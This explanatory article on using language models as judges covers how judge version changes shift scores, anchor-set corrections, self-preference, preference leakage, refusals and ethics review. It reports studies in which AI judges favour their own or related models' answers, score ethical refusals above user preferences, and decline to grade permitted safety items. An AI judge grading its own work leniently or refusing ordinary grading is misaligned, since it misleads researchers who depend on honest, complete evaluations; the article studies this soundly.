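After a provider retires a judge, the university group has to grade its next model with a different judge. Suppose the group also grades single answers as pass or fail. In the spring, the old judge passes 62% of Model A's answers. In the autumn, its replacement passes 54.2% of the answers from a new model, C. Model C may be worse than Model A, or the new judge may be stricter. The group can't tell which from the two percentages alone, because a score depends on both the answers and how the judge grades them.

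### Severity, ranking and what the judge rewards

The simplest difference between two versions is severity. If the new judge scores every answer one point lower on a 10-point scale, the order of the answers stays the same, but some answers that used to reach a pass mark of 7 now fail. A uniform shift like this doesn't affect pairwise comparison, because the judge is equally strict with both answers.

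A new version may also weigh qualities differently. Suppose answer P deserves 9 for accuracy and 5 for clarity, while answer Q deserves 6 and 9. A judge that weighs the two qualities equally scores P at 7 and Q at 7.5. If the new version counts accuracy twice, P gets 7.7 and Q gets 7, so P moves ahead. No formula can convert the old totals into the new ones, because two answers with the same old total can have different new totals.

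A change in ranking between judge versions is often a sign that the new version rewards something different, but it can also be chance variation between reruns. To tell which is more likely, researchers can compare how much the versions disagree with each other with how much each version disagrees with itself when rerun.

### Upgrades that don't improve the judge

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, July 2026) tests whether newer or larger judges are more accurate, using two series of models. One is four open-weight Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and the other is four successive releases from the Chinese company MiniMax, M2 to M2.7. All eight graded the same four datasets, three of which ask which of two answers is better.

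On those three datasets, the team made 18 comparisons between neighbouring models in a series. Only two differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, both between the 1.7-billion and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. On LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky pairs, the smaller model's accuracy was 46% and the larger model's was 62%. No MiniMax release differed from the one before it by more than 2.2 percentage points.

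Two judge versions can be equally accurate and still give different verdicts. If each is right on 85 of 100 pairs but wrong on different pairs, they disagree on 30 verdicts. Their biases can differ too. Yang and colleagues measured a verbosity bias of 0.55 for the smallest Qwen3 model and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. If a group replaced that Qwen3 model with a MiniMax model, long-winded candidates would probably score lower, even if their answers hadn't changed.

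*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) compared individual verdicts from LLM judges with human ones. The judges graded each passage's relevance to a search query from 0 to 3. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite matched the human grades more often than version 3.1 did, but it misgraded 5.7% of the passages that 3.1 had graded correctly.

The effect of an upgrade also depended on the prompt. On passages from 2019, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut exact agreement with humans from 56% to 36% under a prompt that asked for a single grade. Under a prompt with a rubric of questions, the same replacement raised agreement from 39% to 45%. A prompt tested carefully with one version may therefore work badly with the next.

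### The October study of version shift

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested the common belief that newer judges are harsher. They had pairs of older and newer judges use the same prompt to score 348 research proposals derived from machine-learning conference submissions. Three pairs were open-weight models, whose weights the researchers could fix exactly, and two were commercial models accessed through APIs. Forty-eight proposals served as anchors, including 12 sound ones and 12 with known flaws.

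| Change of judge | Average score on the 48 anchors | Average score on a larger pool | Share of the top 30% that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter, but possibly zero | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | 0.45 stricter | 0.73 stricter | 27% |
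| DeepSeek V4 Flash to V4 Pro | 0.42 more lenient | Not measured | Not measured |

The shifts are in units of the scores' standard deviation. They go in both directions, so newer judges are not always harsher, but five pairs are too few to show which direction is more common.

Qwen's version change came closest to a simple change in severity, since the new version was more lenient with weak, middling and strong proposals. Some of the change in which proposals made its top 30% was due to chance, because scoring the pool twice with a single version changed 24% to 29% of the selection.

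Gemma's average score shifted only slightly, but the new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter with the weakest third of proposals and 0.43 more lenient with the strongest third. Its scores also matched human reviewers' ratings of soundness better than the scores of the other five open-weight judges did. Switching to a better judge can therefore still make the old scores useless for comparison.

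Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals in the pool the same score, so its scores barely separated good proposals from bad. It still wrote a specific justification for each one and could list flaws about as well as its predecessor. Rewording the prompt restored part of the spread in scores. A group that checked only the average would have seen a modest shift towards leniency and missed that the scores had become nearly uniform.

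### The November study of peer review

*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) reports the largest shifts. In this study, 20 commercial models reviewed papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They did so in November, before the conference made its decisions, and used the conference's form, which has ratings from 1 to 4, where 3 and 4 favour acceptance.

On 183 randomly drawn papers, Claude Opus 4.6 favoured accepting 62%, while Opus 5.5, released seven months later, favoured accepting 10%. On 60 papers, the share fell from 68% with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen. No paper moved from rejection to acceptance in either comparison. Chance explains very little of these drops, since only one to five papers switched between acceptance and rejection when Guo reran the four models on a sample of 24.

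About 24% of the conference's initial human reviews gave a 3 or 4, so the older versions were much more generous than the human reviewers and the newer ones were stricter. Even when told to give a 3 or 4 to roughly the top 30% of papers, Opus 4.6 gave those scores to 92% of the smaller sample and Opus 5.5 to 12%.

Rankings agreed more closely across versions than raw ratings did. Guo asked each model for a paper's percentile among all submissions. On 57 papers, the percentiles from the two Opus versions had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.87 and 0.94 between two runs of the same version. When each version selected its own top 30%, the two agreed on an average of 46.5 out of 56 papers. Their raw ratings agreed on only 32, about as many as expected by chance.

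To find the source of the drop, Guo removed the scores from the reviews and had each version rate both its own critiques and the other version's. Replacing the older critiques with the newer ones lowered the acceptance share by 35 points for Opus and 51 for Gemini, averaged over the two versions doing the rating. So a large part of the drop came from the critiques, before the judge chose a score. After Guo rewrote the critiques in a neutral format, those from Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 from Opus 4.6. The newer Claude models also objected to a lack of novelty in 46% to 83% of reviews, compared with 18% for Opus 4.6. The judge's criteria seem to have changed, as well as its strictness.

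### From reviewing papers to grading model answers

The 52-point drop is a poor forecast for an ordinary grading run. Guo's models gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews, and the cutoff for acceptance falls between those two ratings, so a modest change in severity can move a large share of papers across it. Reviewers also have no official answer to check against. In the study of Taiwanese examinations, judges of different strength gave nearly the same scores when they had a full rubric, so a new version would probably shift scores less there.

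Results on model answers are more moderate. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro with 3.5 Flash on chatbot answers and on summaries that people had already scored from 0 to 1. The newer model's scores were 0.03 to 0.07 higher relative to the human scores. A shift this small could still reverse the order of two candidates if a different judge scored each one.

The subject being graded also matters. Mistral Small 3.2 gave nearly every proposal the same score, but it separated good code from bad when Zhang and Yang tested it on code review.

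Pairwise grading removes a uniform shift in severity, but it doesn't guarantee a stable ranking. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges compare answers in 4,000 contests from Chatbot Arena, each with a human vote. The contests involved nine models, or 36 pairs. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each ordered two pairs differently from the voters. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 each ordered six differently, and GPT-6 Luna ordered 15 differently, compared with an average of 18 for random guessing.

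These judges are different models, not successive versions of one, so the study is most relevant to a group that has to switch to another provider or a cheaper model. The voters aren't necessarily right, but two groups that graded the same nine candidates, one with Haiku and the other with Luna, would have published very different rankings.

The peer-review results are good evidence that changing the judge version can shift scores far more than rerunning the same version does. The size and direction of the shift could differ on another task, so a group has to measure both on the kind of answers it grades.

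### Regrading old answers

The most direct remedy is to regrade the old answers with the new judge. In the spring and autumn example, the group would send Model A's saved answers to the judge that graded Model C. The group needs neither the old judge nor Model A to do this, and at the prices quoted earlier, grading a few hundred answers costs a few dollars.

HELM, a public benchmark from Stanford, used a commercial scoring service called Perspective API to measure how often models produced offensive text, and kept each model's score from the time the model joined. In April 2023, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues sent the saved texts of all 37 models through the service again (*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, 2023). The results of 13 models changed on the benchmark's main measure, which altered 24 positions in the ranking. One OpenAI model rose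 from 35th to 23rd with the same text.

Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that maintainers of such benchmarks keep a control set of texts and score it again whenever they add a model. If the control scores have changed, the maintainers should regrade every earlier model. This is also a good reason for researchers to publish the answers of the models they test, because others can't regrade a model from its percentage score alone.

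Regrading all the candidates with the same judge version makes their scores comparable, but not necessarily accurate. It can also change a result the group has already published.

### Running both judges on an overlap

Until the old judge is shut down, the group can have both versions grade the same answers. Suppose they grade 200 answers, and the old judge passes 22 that the new one fails, while the new judge passes 6 that the old one fails. The new judge's pass rate is lower by 16/200, or 8 percentage points. The standard error is √(22 + 6 − 16²/200) / 200, or about 2.6 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 3 to 13 points. The group can be fairly sure that the new judge is stricter, but the size of the difference is still uncertain.

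Scoring even a few of the same items with both judge versions can reveal a large shift in scores. In the essay-scoring study, Sunkavalli found that a check of 20 essays detected four of the five version changes.

Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 calls, on anchors that include both good and bad work. If the new judge gives more than half of the anchors the same score or fails to separate good from bad, the group shouldn't use it. Otherwise, if the ranking has changed by more than reruns of either version would explain, the group should regrade everything. If only the severity has changed, the group can convert the old scores.

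The researchers set the thresholds after seeing part of their data, so they are sensible defaults rather than established limits. A small overlap can also understate how much two judge versions disagree. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 placed 12.5% of the anchors on opposite sides of an acceptance line, but they did so for 33% of a larger pool. Converting the scores reduced the disagreement in the larger pool to 19%.

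Converting one judge's scores to the other's scale corrects averages much better than individual scores. For both Qwen and Gemma, a linear conversion removed less than 8% of the variation in score changes between proposals. Having both judges score the same proposals also can't show which judge is more accurate.

### Correcting with an anchor set

To find out which judge is more accurate, the group needs an anchor set, which is a fixed set of answers with trusted human grades. Li points out that a change in the candidate can't affect these answers, because they are already written and graded. If the judge's scores on them change by more than chance would explain, the judge has changed. When the judge switched from Gemini 3.1 Pro to 3.5 Flash in simulated monitoring of a live product, this method identified the judge as the source of the change in all 60 runs.

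Li also found that repeating an ordinary 5% significance test after every new observation raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs where nothing had changed. A group that checks its judge every week should use a method designed for repeated tests.

An anchor set also makes it possible to correct a pass rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapted a formula that epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It needs two figures, which the group estimates from the anchors:

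- Sensitivity is the share of truly good answers that the judge passes.
- Specificity is the share of truly bad answers that the judge fails.

The judge's observed pass rate combines good answers that it rightly passes with bad ones that it wrongly passes:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true pass rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

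Suppose Model A and Model C each wrote 1,000 answers, of which 600 are good. The old judge, which grades Model A, has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80. It passes 540 of the good answers and 80 of the 400 bad ones, so Model A scores 62%. Model C's judge has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.92. It passes 510 good answers and 32 bad ones, so Model C scores 54.2%.

The corrected rates are:

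- old judge: (0.62 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.42 / 0.70 = 60%
- new judge: (0.542 + 0.92 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.92 − 1) = 0.462 / 0.77 = 60%

The two models are equally good, and the whole difference of 7.8 points came from the judges. Adding 7.8 points to every new score wouldn't have fixed this, because the gap between the judges depends on the model's true pass rate. The judges would differ by 9.9 points on a model with a true pass rate of 30%, and by 5.7 points on one at 90%.

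### When error rates differ between candidates

The formula assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on every candidate. Suppose another model, D, also has a true pass rate of 60%, but its wrong answers sound more convincing. The new judge's specificity on D's answers is 0.80 instead of 0.92, so the judge passes 59% of them. If the group corrects that figure with the specificity it measured on Model C's answers, it gets (0.59 + 0.92 − 1) / 0.77, or 66.2%. The correction increases D's apparent lead over C from 4.8 points to 6.2, although the two models have the same true pass rate.

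Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more serious case in real data. Two judges graded answers from the open-weight models Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known correct answers. Measured against those answers, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. With Mistral Large as the judge, the uncorrected scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 19 to 49 that excluded the true difference.

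The warning sign was the formula's denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. In the biology test it was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Dividing by a small number magnifies every error, and the two models shouldn't have shared a correction because their values differed. Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

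Another method, PPI++, was more stable. It takes the average human grade on a sample of one candidate's own answers, then adjusts it based on the difference between the judge's pass rates on the remaining answers and on the sample. When the judge is poor, the method relies mainly on the human grades. In the biology test it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points instead of 4.8. Fiedler advises researchers to report both error rates for each candidate and to weaken their claims when the rates are poor or clearly different.

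### When the anchor set is small

The correction also depends on how well the group knows the two error rates. Suppose the new judge grades 500 of Model C's answers and the group has only 40 anchors, 20 good and 20 bad. Under Lee and colleagues' variance formula, the corrected rate of 60% has a standard error of about 7.6 points and a 95% interval of about 45% to 75%. The uncorrected rate of 54.2% is 5.8 points too low, but its standard error is only 2.2 points, so on average it would be closer to the true rate than the corrected one. With 200 anchors, the corrected rate's interval narrows to about 52% to 68%.

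More test answers can't make up for too few anchors. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, getting an interval less than 10 points wide takes about 200 anchors, even with unlimited test answers. They suggest grading a small pilot set first, then collecting more of whichever kind of anchor, good or bad, contributes most to the uncertainty.

For the university group's pairwise comparisons, an anchor is a pair of answers with a trusted human preference. At the pace Feng and colleagues measured, one person would need 24 to 35 hours to grade 200 pairs. The group could reuse these pairs with each new judge, as long as they still resemble the answers the judge is grading.

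Public anchors may also end up in a later judge's training data. Guo found that Claude Opus 5.5 could name the first author of 27 papers from an earlier ICLR conference from their titles alone, and it gave no wrong names. A judge that had similarly memorized the human grades would be more accurate on the anchors than on new answers, so the correction would be too small. The group should keep at least some of its anchors private.

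## Whether the judge favours its maker's models and values

A judge may favour one candidate for reasons unrelated to quality, even when the same version grades them all. The companies that sell hosted judges also sell models that compete with the candidates.

### Conflict of interest and bias

A conflict of interest depends on who controls the judge and what they stand to gain. Suppose the university group's Model A is gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and the judge is GPT-5. OpenAI then controls the grader of its own model, which is a conflict of interest even if every verdict is fair. Such conflicts are probably common. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 review that found OpenAI's models to be the most popular judges in medical AI benchmarks.

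A judge's bias is a pattern in its verdicts, so someone has to measure it. The provider need not intend it, because the training that shapes how a model writes can also shape what it rates highly. Even an open-weight judge run on a university's own machines can favour its own family of models, although the university gains nothing. A provider with a strong commercial interest may still sell a fair judge.

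The maker's conflict of interest matters mainly because outsiders can't inspect the judge. Even a group that measures no bias today can't rule out a hidden change later, like the limits Anthropic briefly put on Claude Fable 5.

### Measuring self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, or those of related models, more than their quality warrants. A judge that prefers its own answer in 90% of comparisons may be biased, but the percentage alone isn't enough to establish this, because its answers may really be better in 90% of them.

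One solution is to keep the answer fixed and change the judge. Ansari and colleagues had eight models answer the same questions, then had each model rank all eight answers. For each answer they calculated:

rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it

Suppose the other seven judges rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second. The bias is 5 − 2, or 3 places. A better answer would get better ranks from all eight judges, so the subtraction largely removes the effect of quality.

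Another solution is to keep the judge fixed and change the answer. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) started with cases where the judge's own answer was wrong or worse than a rival's. They measured how likely the judge was to choose it anyway, then substituted a similarly poor answer from another model and measured again. They counted only the difference as self-preference, because a judge that can't answer a question often can't spot a wrong answer to it, whoever wrote it. On 50 multiple-choice questions, Qwen 2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 62% and other models' wrong answers about 43%, a difference of 19 points.

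### The 2024 findings and a later check

In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that judges could recognise their own news summaries and tended to prefer them, and that the two were correlated. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) tested eight models and found a significant bias in GPT-4. Nobody had told the judges which texts were theirs, so the study suggested familiarity as the cause, meaning that a judge may overrate text it would have been likely to write itself.

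Roytburg and colleagues repeated the news-summary experiment and three later ones with their control. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference found by the original methods exceeded the control. GPT-4's result reversed. When a rival's summary was better, GPT-4 gave its own a probability of nearly 50%, but gave other models' inferior summaries an even higher one. GPT-5 had graded which summaries were better, so this check also relied on a model's grading. Some larger Qwen and Llama models still clearly preferred their own answers on multiple-choice questions.

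*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with known answers and reported that step-by-step reasoning reduced harmful self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues found little support for this, and reasoning made the bias worse in some Qwen models. Choosing a judge that reasons before giving its verdict therefore does not reliably reduce the bias.

### Measurements on newer judges

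Ansari and colleagues tested two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family on 620 questions from practising US physicians. They hid the models' names and randomised the order of the answers. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did.

| Judge | Share of rival answers it ranked below its own | Rank bias, in places |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 2.94 |
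| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 73.7% | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.8% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.8% | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 0.32 |

Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above almost every rival's, but the other judges also placed them about second on average. It therefore couldn't have favoured itself by much more than one place, and its bias was close to that maximum. GPT-5.6 Sol could favour itself by more, because the other judges gave its answers an average rank of about 4.7. It gave them about 1.7. Qwen 3.5 122B usually ranked its own answers near the bottom, but the other judges ranked them even lower.

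A judge's preference for its own answers can show in its rankings even when it doesn't show in its scores. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5, but still ranked them above nearly 94% of competing answers. It probably graded all answers strictly, but its own less so. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers when the study appeared, so in some cases the other judges, not GPT-5.6 Terra, may have been wrong.

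Ansari's average bias of 1.22 places doesn't necessarily contradict the 10.4% that remained after Roytburg and colleagues applied their control, because the two methods count different things. If a judge treats a wrong drug dose as correct, it will recommend that dose in its own answer and approve of it in other models' answers. Roytburg's control would remove most of this effect, whereas Ansari's method would count it as bias, because judges that identify the dose as wrong would rank the answer lower. The cause makes little difference to anyone publishing a ranking, since the judge's own model gains places either way. Most of the judges that Roytburg and colleagues tested were also older open-weight models.

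A detailed rubric doesn't remove self-preference. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had judges decide whether programs met criteria that a computer could check. When a program failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times more likely to mark it as passing if GPT-5 had written it than if an unrelated model had. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge in this experiment, with 97% of its verdicts correct. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) likewise found pronounced self-preference in several models that were good at telling strong answers from weak ones.

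On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, Pombal and colleagues compared each judge with the majority vote of five judges from different families. After they adjusted for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 extra points out of 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave itself 1.5, and Llama 4 Maverick gave itself none. The comparison may understate GPT-5's bias because the five reference judges included OpenAI's gpt-oss. In a separate test with open-weight judges, self-preference was much stronger in pairwise comparison than in rubric grading, so the university group's pairwise method is more vulnerable to it.

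Judges can also favour other models from their own family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had four families of open-weight models compare one another's answers, with no judge grading its own. A candidate received on average 6.7 percentage points more support from the judge in its own family than from the other judges, with a range of 3.4 to 8.4. A bias of that size could make a model that wins 47% of comparisons appear to win 54%. Controlling for human preferences didn't reduce the effect. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, token by token, which is consistent with judges favouring familiar text but doesn't prove it. The study tested no commercial judges.

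*CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, used judges from several makers and found no strong pattern of them favouring models from their own family. Its comparisons between models stayed stable whichever judge it used, except when Gemini 3.1 Pro graded alone. Self-preference seems to depend heavily on the judge and the task, so a group should measure it on the kind of answers it will grade.

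### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour another company's model if that model learned from the judge's outputs. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes how this happens. A developer trains an open model on thousands of answers written by GPT, and the model picks up GPT's tone and layout along with the content. When GPT later grades the model, the familiar style can raise its score.

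To test this, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of two open models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. The three models that generated the answers then judged the copies in pairs.

The leakage score compares a copy's win rate when its own teacher judges with its average win rate under both teachers. Suppose the GPT-trained copy beats the Gemini-trained copy 60% of the time when GPT judges and 40% when Gemini judges. Its average is 50%, so its win rate under GPT is 20% above its average. The Gemini-trained copy wins 60% of the time when Gemini judges and 40% when GPT does, which also gives 20%. The leakage score is the average of these two results, which is 20%. If one copy were simply better, it would win more often under both judges.

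For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6% with Mistral and 27.9% with Qwen. For Llama and Gemini, it was 16.4% with Mistral and 21.9% with Qwen. For GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero with both, so leakage doesn't always occur. Leakage also weakened as the judge became less closely related to the teacher. With Mistral, the score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when the judge was a sibling from the same series, and to 2.8% when it was from an older series.

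Leakage also depends on how the developer uses the teacher. It rose with the share of teacher-written text in the training data, and the researchers found no safe threshold. When they trained Mistral on the teacher's preferences between pairs of answers rather than its text, the leakage score was only 5.2%. Judges recognised their own students' answers no better than chance, although a small classifier could identify the teacher from the answers 82% of the time.

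Leakage is a particular problem for open-weight models, because many developers have trained them on commercial models' answers. Suppose Model A's developer used GPT's answers and Model B's developer used answers written by people. A GPT judge might then prefer A for its style, even though neither developer has any connection with OpenAI. The university group may not be able to find out what each model was trained on, since developers often don't disclose their training data, and the competing-use clauses give them a reason not to disclose their use of commercial outputs. The group can still have another company's model grade the same answers. If A's win rate falls from 54% to 48% under the second judge, leakage is one possible explanation.

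Evidence from real leaderboards is limited. Li and colleagues found that three Vicuna models ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 was the judge, than on a leaderboard based on human votes. Three models are too few to separate leakage from other differences between the leaderboards.

### Refusals and the provider's norms

Developers train their models to follow rules about what is harmful or inappropriate, and a judge may apply those rules when it grades. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, tested this by comparing users' votes on 49,938 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena with verdicts from GPT-4o and the open-weight Llama 3 70B. Answers that refused a request on ethical grounds won 8% of the time with users, 31% with GPT-4o and 27% with Llama.

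Part of this gap arises because users declared ties far more often than the judges did. With ties excluded, ethical refusals won about 14% of the time with users, 38% with GPT-4o and 32% with Llama. Technical refusals, such as a model explaining that it has no access to live data, won 26%, 31% and 27% of the time respectively. The judges therefore favoured refusals more than users did mainly when the refusals were on ethical grounds. Since Llama showed the same pattern as GPT-4o, the cause is more likely to be safety training that many developers share than one provider's commercial interest.

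Pasch doesn't claim that the users were right. They were voting on responses to their own requests, and someone who wants help with something harmful has a reason to dislike a refusal. But a researcher who reports that a model is "preferred" should say whether users or a safety-trained judge preferred it.

The effect is small on an ordinary set of prompts. If Model A refuses 25 of the university group's 500 prompts on ethical grounds, the difference between 14% and 38% amounts to about six extra wins, or 1.2 percentage points. The effect could decide the result on a benchmark of sensitive requests, where an open-weight model whose developer deliberately reduced its refusals would be at a disadvantage even if users preferred it.

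Refusals also cause problems in audits of social bias, which test whether a model treats groups of people differently. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and Gunes, 2026) tested four model judges on such audits. The judges either flagged most responses or rated refusals as unbiased. For the two judges that could tell responses apart, including refusals reduced the measured disparity between nationalities. A model that refuses one nationality's requests more often treats people unequally, but none of the audit methods detected this difference in refusals.

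### When the judge declines to grade

A hosted judge sometimes refuses to return a verdict. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, found that a Claude judge refused to grade two of the six safety items in a Portuguese version of MT-Bench, whatever the candidate answered. The API treated each refusal as a normal reply, not an error, so the items dropped out of the average without warning. The team had to correct eight earlier project reports.

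Those refusals shrank the sample and removed the most sensitive topics, but they affected every candidate equally. Refusals do more damage when they depend on the answer being graded. Suppose an open model gives 60 safe answers and 40 harmful ones to 100 dangerous requests. The judge grades all the safe answers but declines to grade 30 of the harmful ones. If the script drops the missing verdicts, 60 of the remaining 70 answers are safe, and the model scores 86% instead of 60%. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random", because whether a verdict is missing depends on what it would have been. In this example the error favours the more harmful model, since more of its bad answers are dropped.

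Judges also refuse items outside safety tests. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) reports that one judge declined a quarter of the items that asked which of two passages from a collection of COVID-19 research was more relevant to a topic, while another declined none. The paper recommends reporting worst-case bounds. In the example above, the group would count the 30 missing answers first as all unsafe and then as all safe, which gives a range of 60% to 90%. The range is wide, but it shows how much is missing, which the 86% figure does not.

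### What each remedy fixes

Hiding the candidates' names prevents a judge from reacting to a brand, but brand recognition seems to be a small part of the problem. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names on 200 questions, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. Changing the style of the answers does more. Li and colleagues had another model rewrite answers to remove stylistic cues, which cut leakage between GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) also found that giving all the answers a common style reduced self-preference. But the judge then grades rewritten text, so this works better as a check than as the main result.

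Using judges from several makers reduces the effect of any one judge's preference for its maker's models. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of judges from five model families reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it. The group should leave out any judge related to a candidate model and publish each judge's results separately, so that readers can see whether one scores a particular model unusually high. A mixed panel won't correct a norm that all its judges share, such as scoring ethical refusals generously.

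Disclosure helps readers decide how much to trust the verdicts, although it doesn't change them. The group should name the judge's maker, state any known link to the candidates or their training data, and report how many items the judge declined to grade for each candidate. Pasch suggests that developers publish evaluation cards describing a judge's known tendencies, including how it treats refusals.

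Human graders can supply the missing verdicts and check whether a judge's preference for its own answers is deserved and whether a correction works. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 wrongly favoured models trained on its outputs 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly favoured their rivals. Adjusting its verdicts with a separate set of examples reduced the difference to 7.3 points. To save time, the group could have people grade only the pairs on which judges from different makers disagree, plus a random sample of the rest to catch errors that all the judges share.

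## What an ethics review has to consider

A research ethics board, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, protects the people who take part in studies. Before a study starts, the board checks that the risks are reasonable, that participants know what they are agreeing to, and that the researchers will keep participants' information safe. The university group invented its 500 prompts, so it has no participants and would usually not need approval, but a group that grades answers to real people's messages may need it.

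### The US test

The main federal rules, known as the Common Rule, cover research that the government conducts or funds, and many universities apply them more widely. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) recommends asking, in order, whether the activity is research, whether it involves human subjects, and whether an exemption applies.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020) defines research as a systematic investigation, which can include testing and evaluation, "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A published comparison of two models fits that definition, but a hospital's test of a chatbot may not if its only purpose is to decide whether to keep using it.

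A human subject is a living person about whom a researcher either obtains information through interaction with that person and then uses or analyses it, or obtains or uses identifiable private information. Invented prompts meet neither condition. Volunteers who grade answers are harder to classify. If they only say which answer is better, they provide information about the answers, but a study of how often graders contradict themselves collects information about the graders.

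Information is private if the person who provided it can reasonably expect that it won't become public. A message to a clinic is private, but a question typed into Chatbot Arena probably isn't, because the site warns visitors that it may publish their conversations.

HHS recommends that researchers not decide for themselves whether a study of coded data involves human subjects. Asking is sensible even when the answer seems obvious, because some universities review projects that have no participants. The University of Bath, for example, gave ethical approval for Davidson and colleagues' study of providers' published terms.

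### The European test

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to "personal data", meaning any information about a person who is identified or could be identified by means that someone is reasonably likely to use. It applies whether or not the project counts as human-subjects research, and a message can be personal data even if its writer posted it publicly. To use health data, researchers need an ordinary legal basis and must also meet a further condition, such as the patient's explicit consent or a research provision in law with suitable safeguards.

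A hospital that replaces names with codes and keeps the key still holds personal data. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that such data may not be personal data for a recipient that has no reasonable means of identifying the people concerned. The case involved the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks. It had collected comments from a bank's former shareholders and creditors and sent some of them, with codes in place of names, to the consultancy Deloitte for assessment. Because the agency itself could identify the writers, it still had to tell them who would receive their comments.

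A hospital that sends coded messages to a hosted judge is in much the same position as the agency. Removing names may reduce the provider's obligations, but the hospital must still tell its patients about the provider.

### Two hundred patients and a hosted judge

Suppose 200 patients agree to ask an open-weight model health questions, and the model runs on their hospital's own computers. The research team later decides to have a hosted commercial model grade the answers.

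The patients wrote their messages for the study, so the team obtained the information by interacting with them. According to HHS, such research involves human subjects even if the investigator removes every identifier before analysing the data. The team can't avoid review by deleting names, though the work may qualify for an exemption. If the board has already approved the study, the team should ask it to approve the use of the commercial model before sending any messages to the provider.

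A separate laboratory's work might not involve human subjects if the laboratory received only coded transcripts that the hospital had collected for another purpose, and if the hospital agreed not to release the key during the patients' lifetimes. But hospital staff who supplied the transcripts and then helped to interpret the verdicts or write the paper would be doing human-subjects research.

### Consent

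The patients agreed to use a model inside the hospital. If the consent form promised that their messages would stay there, the team would break that promise by sending the messages to a commercial model's provider.

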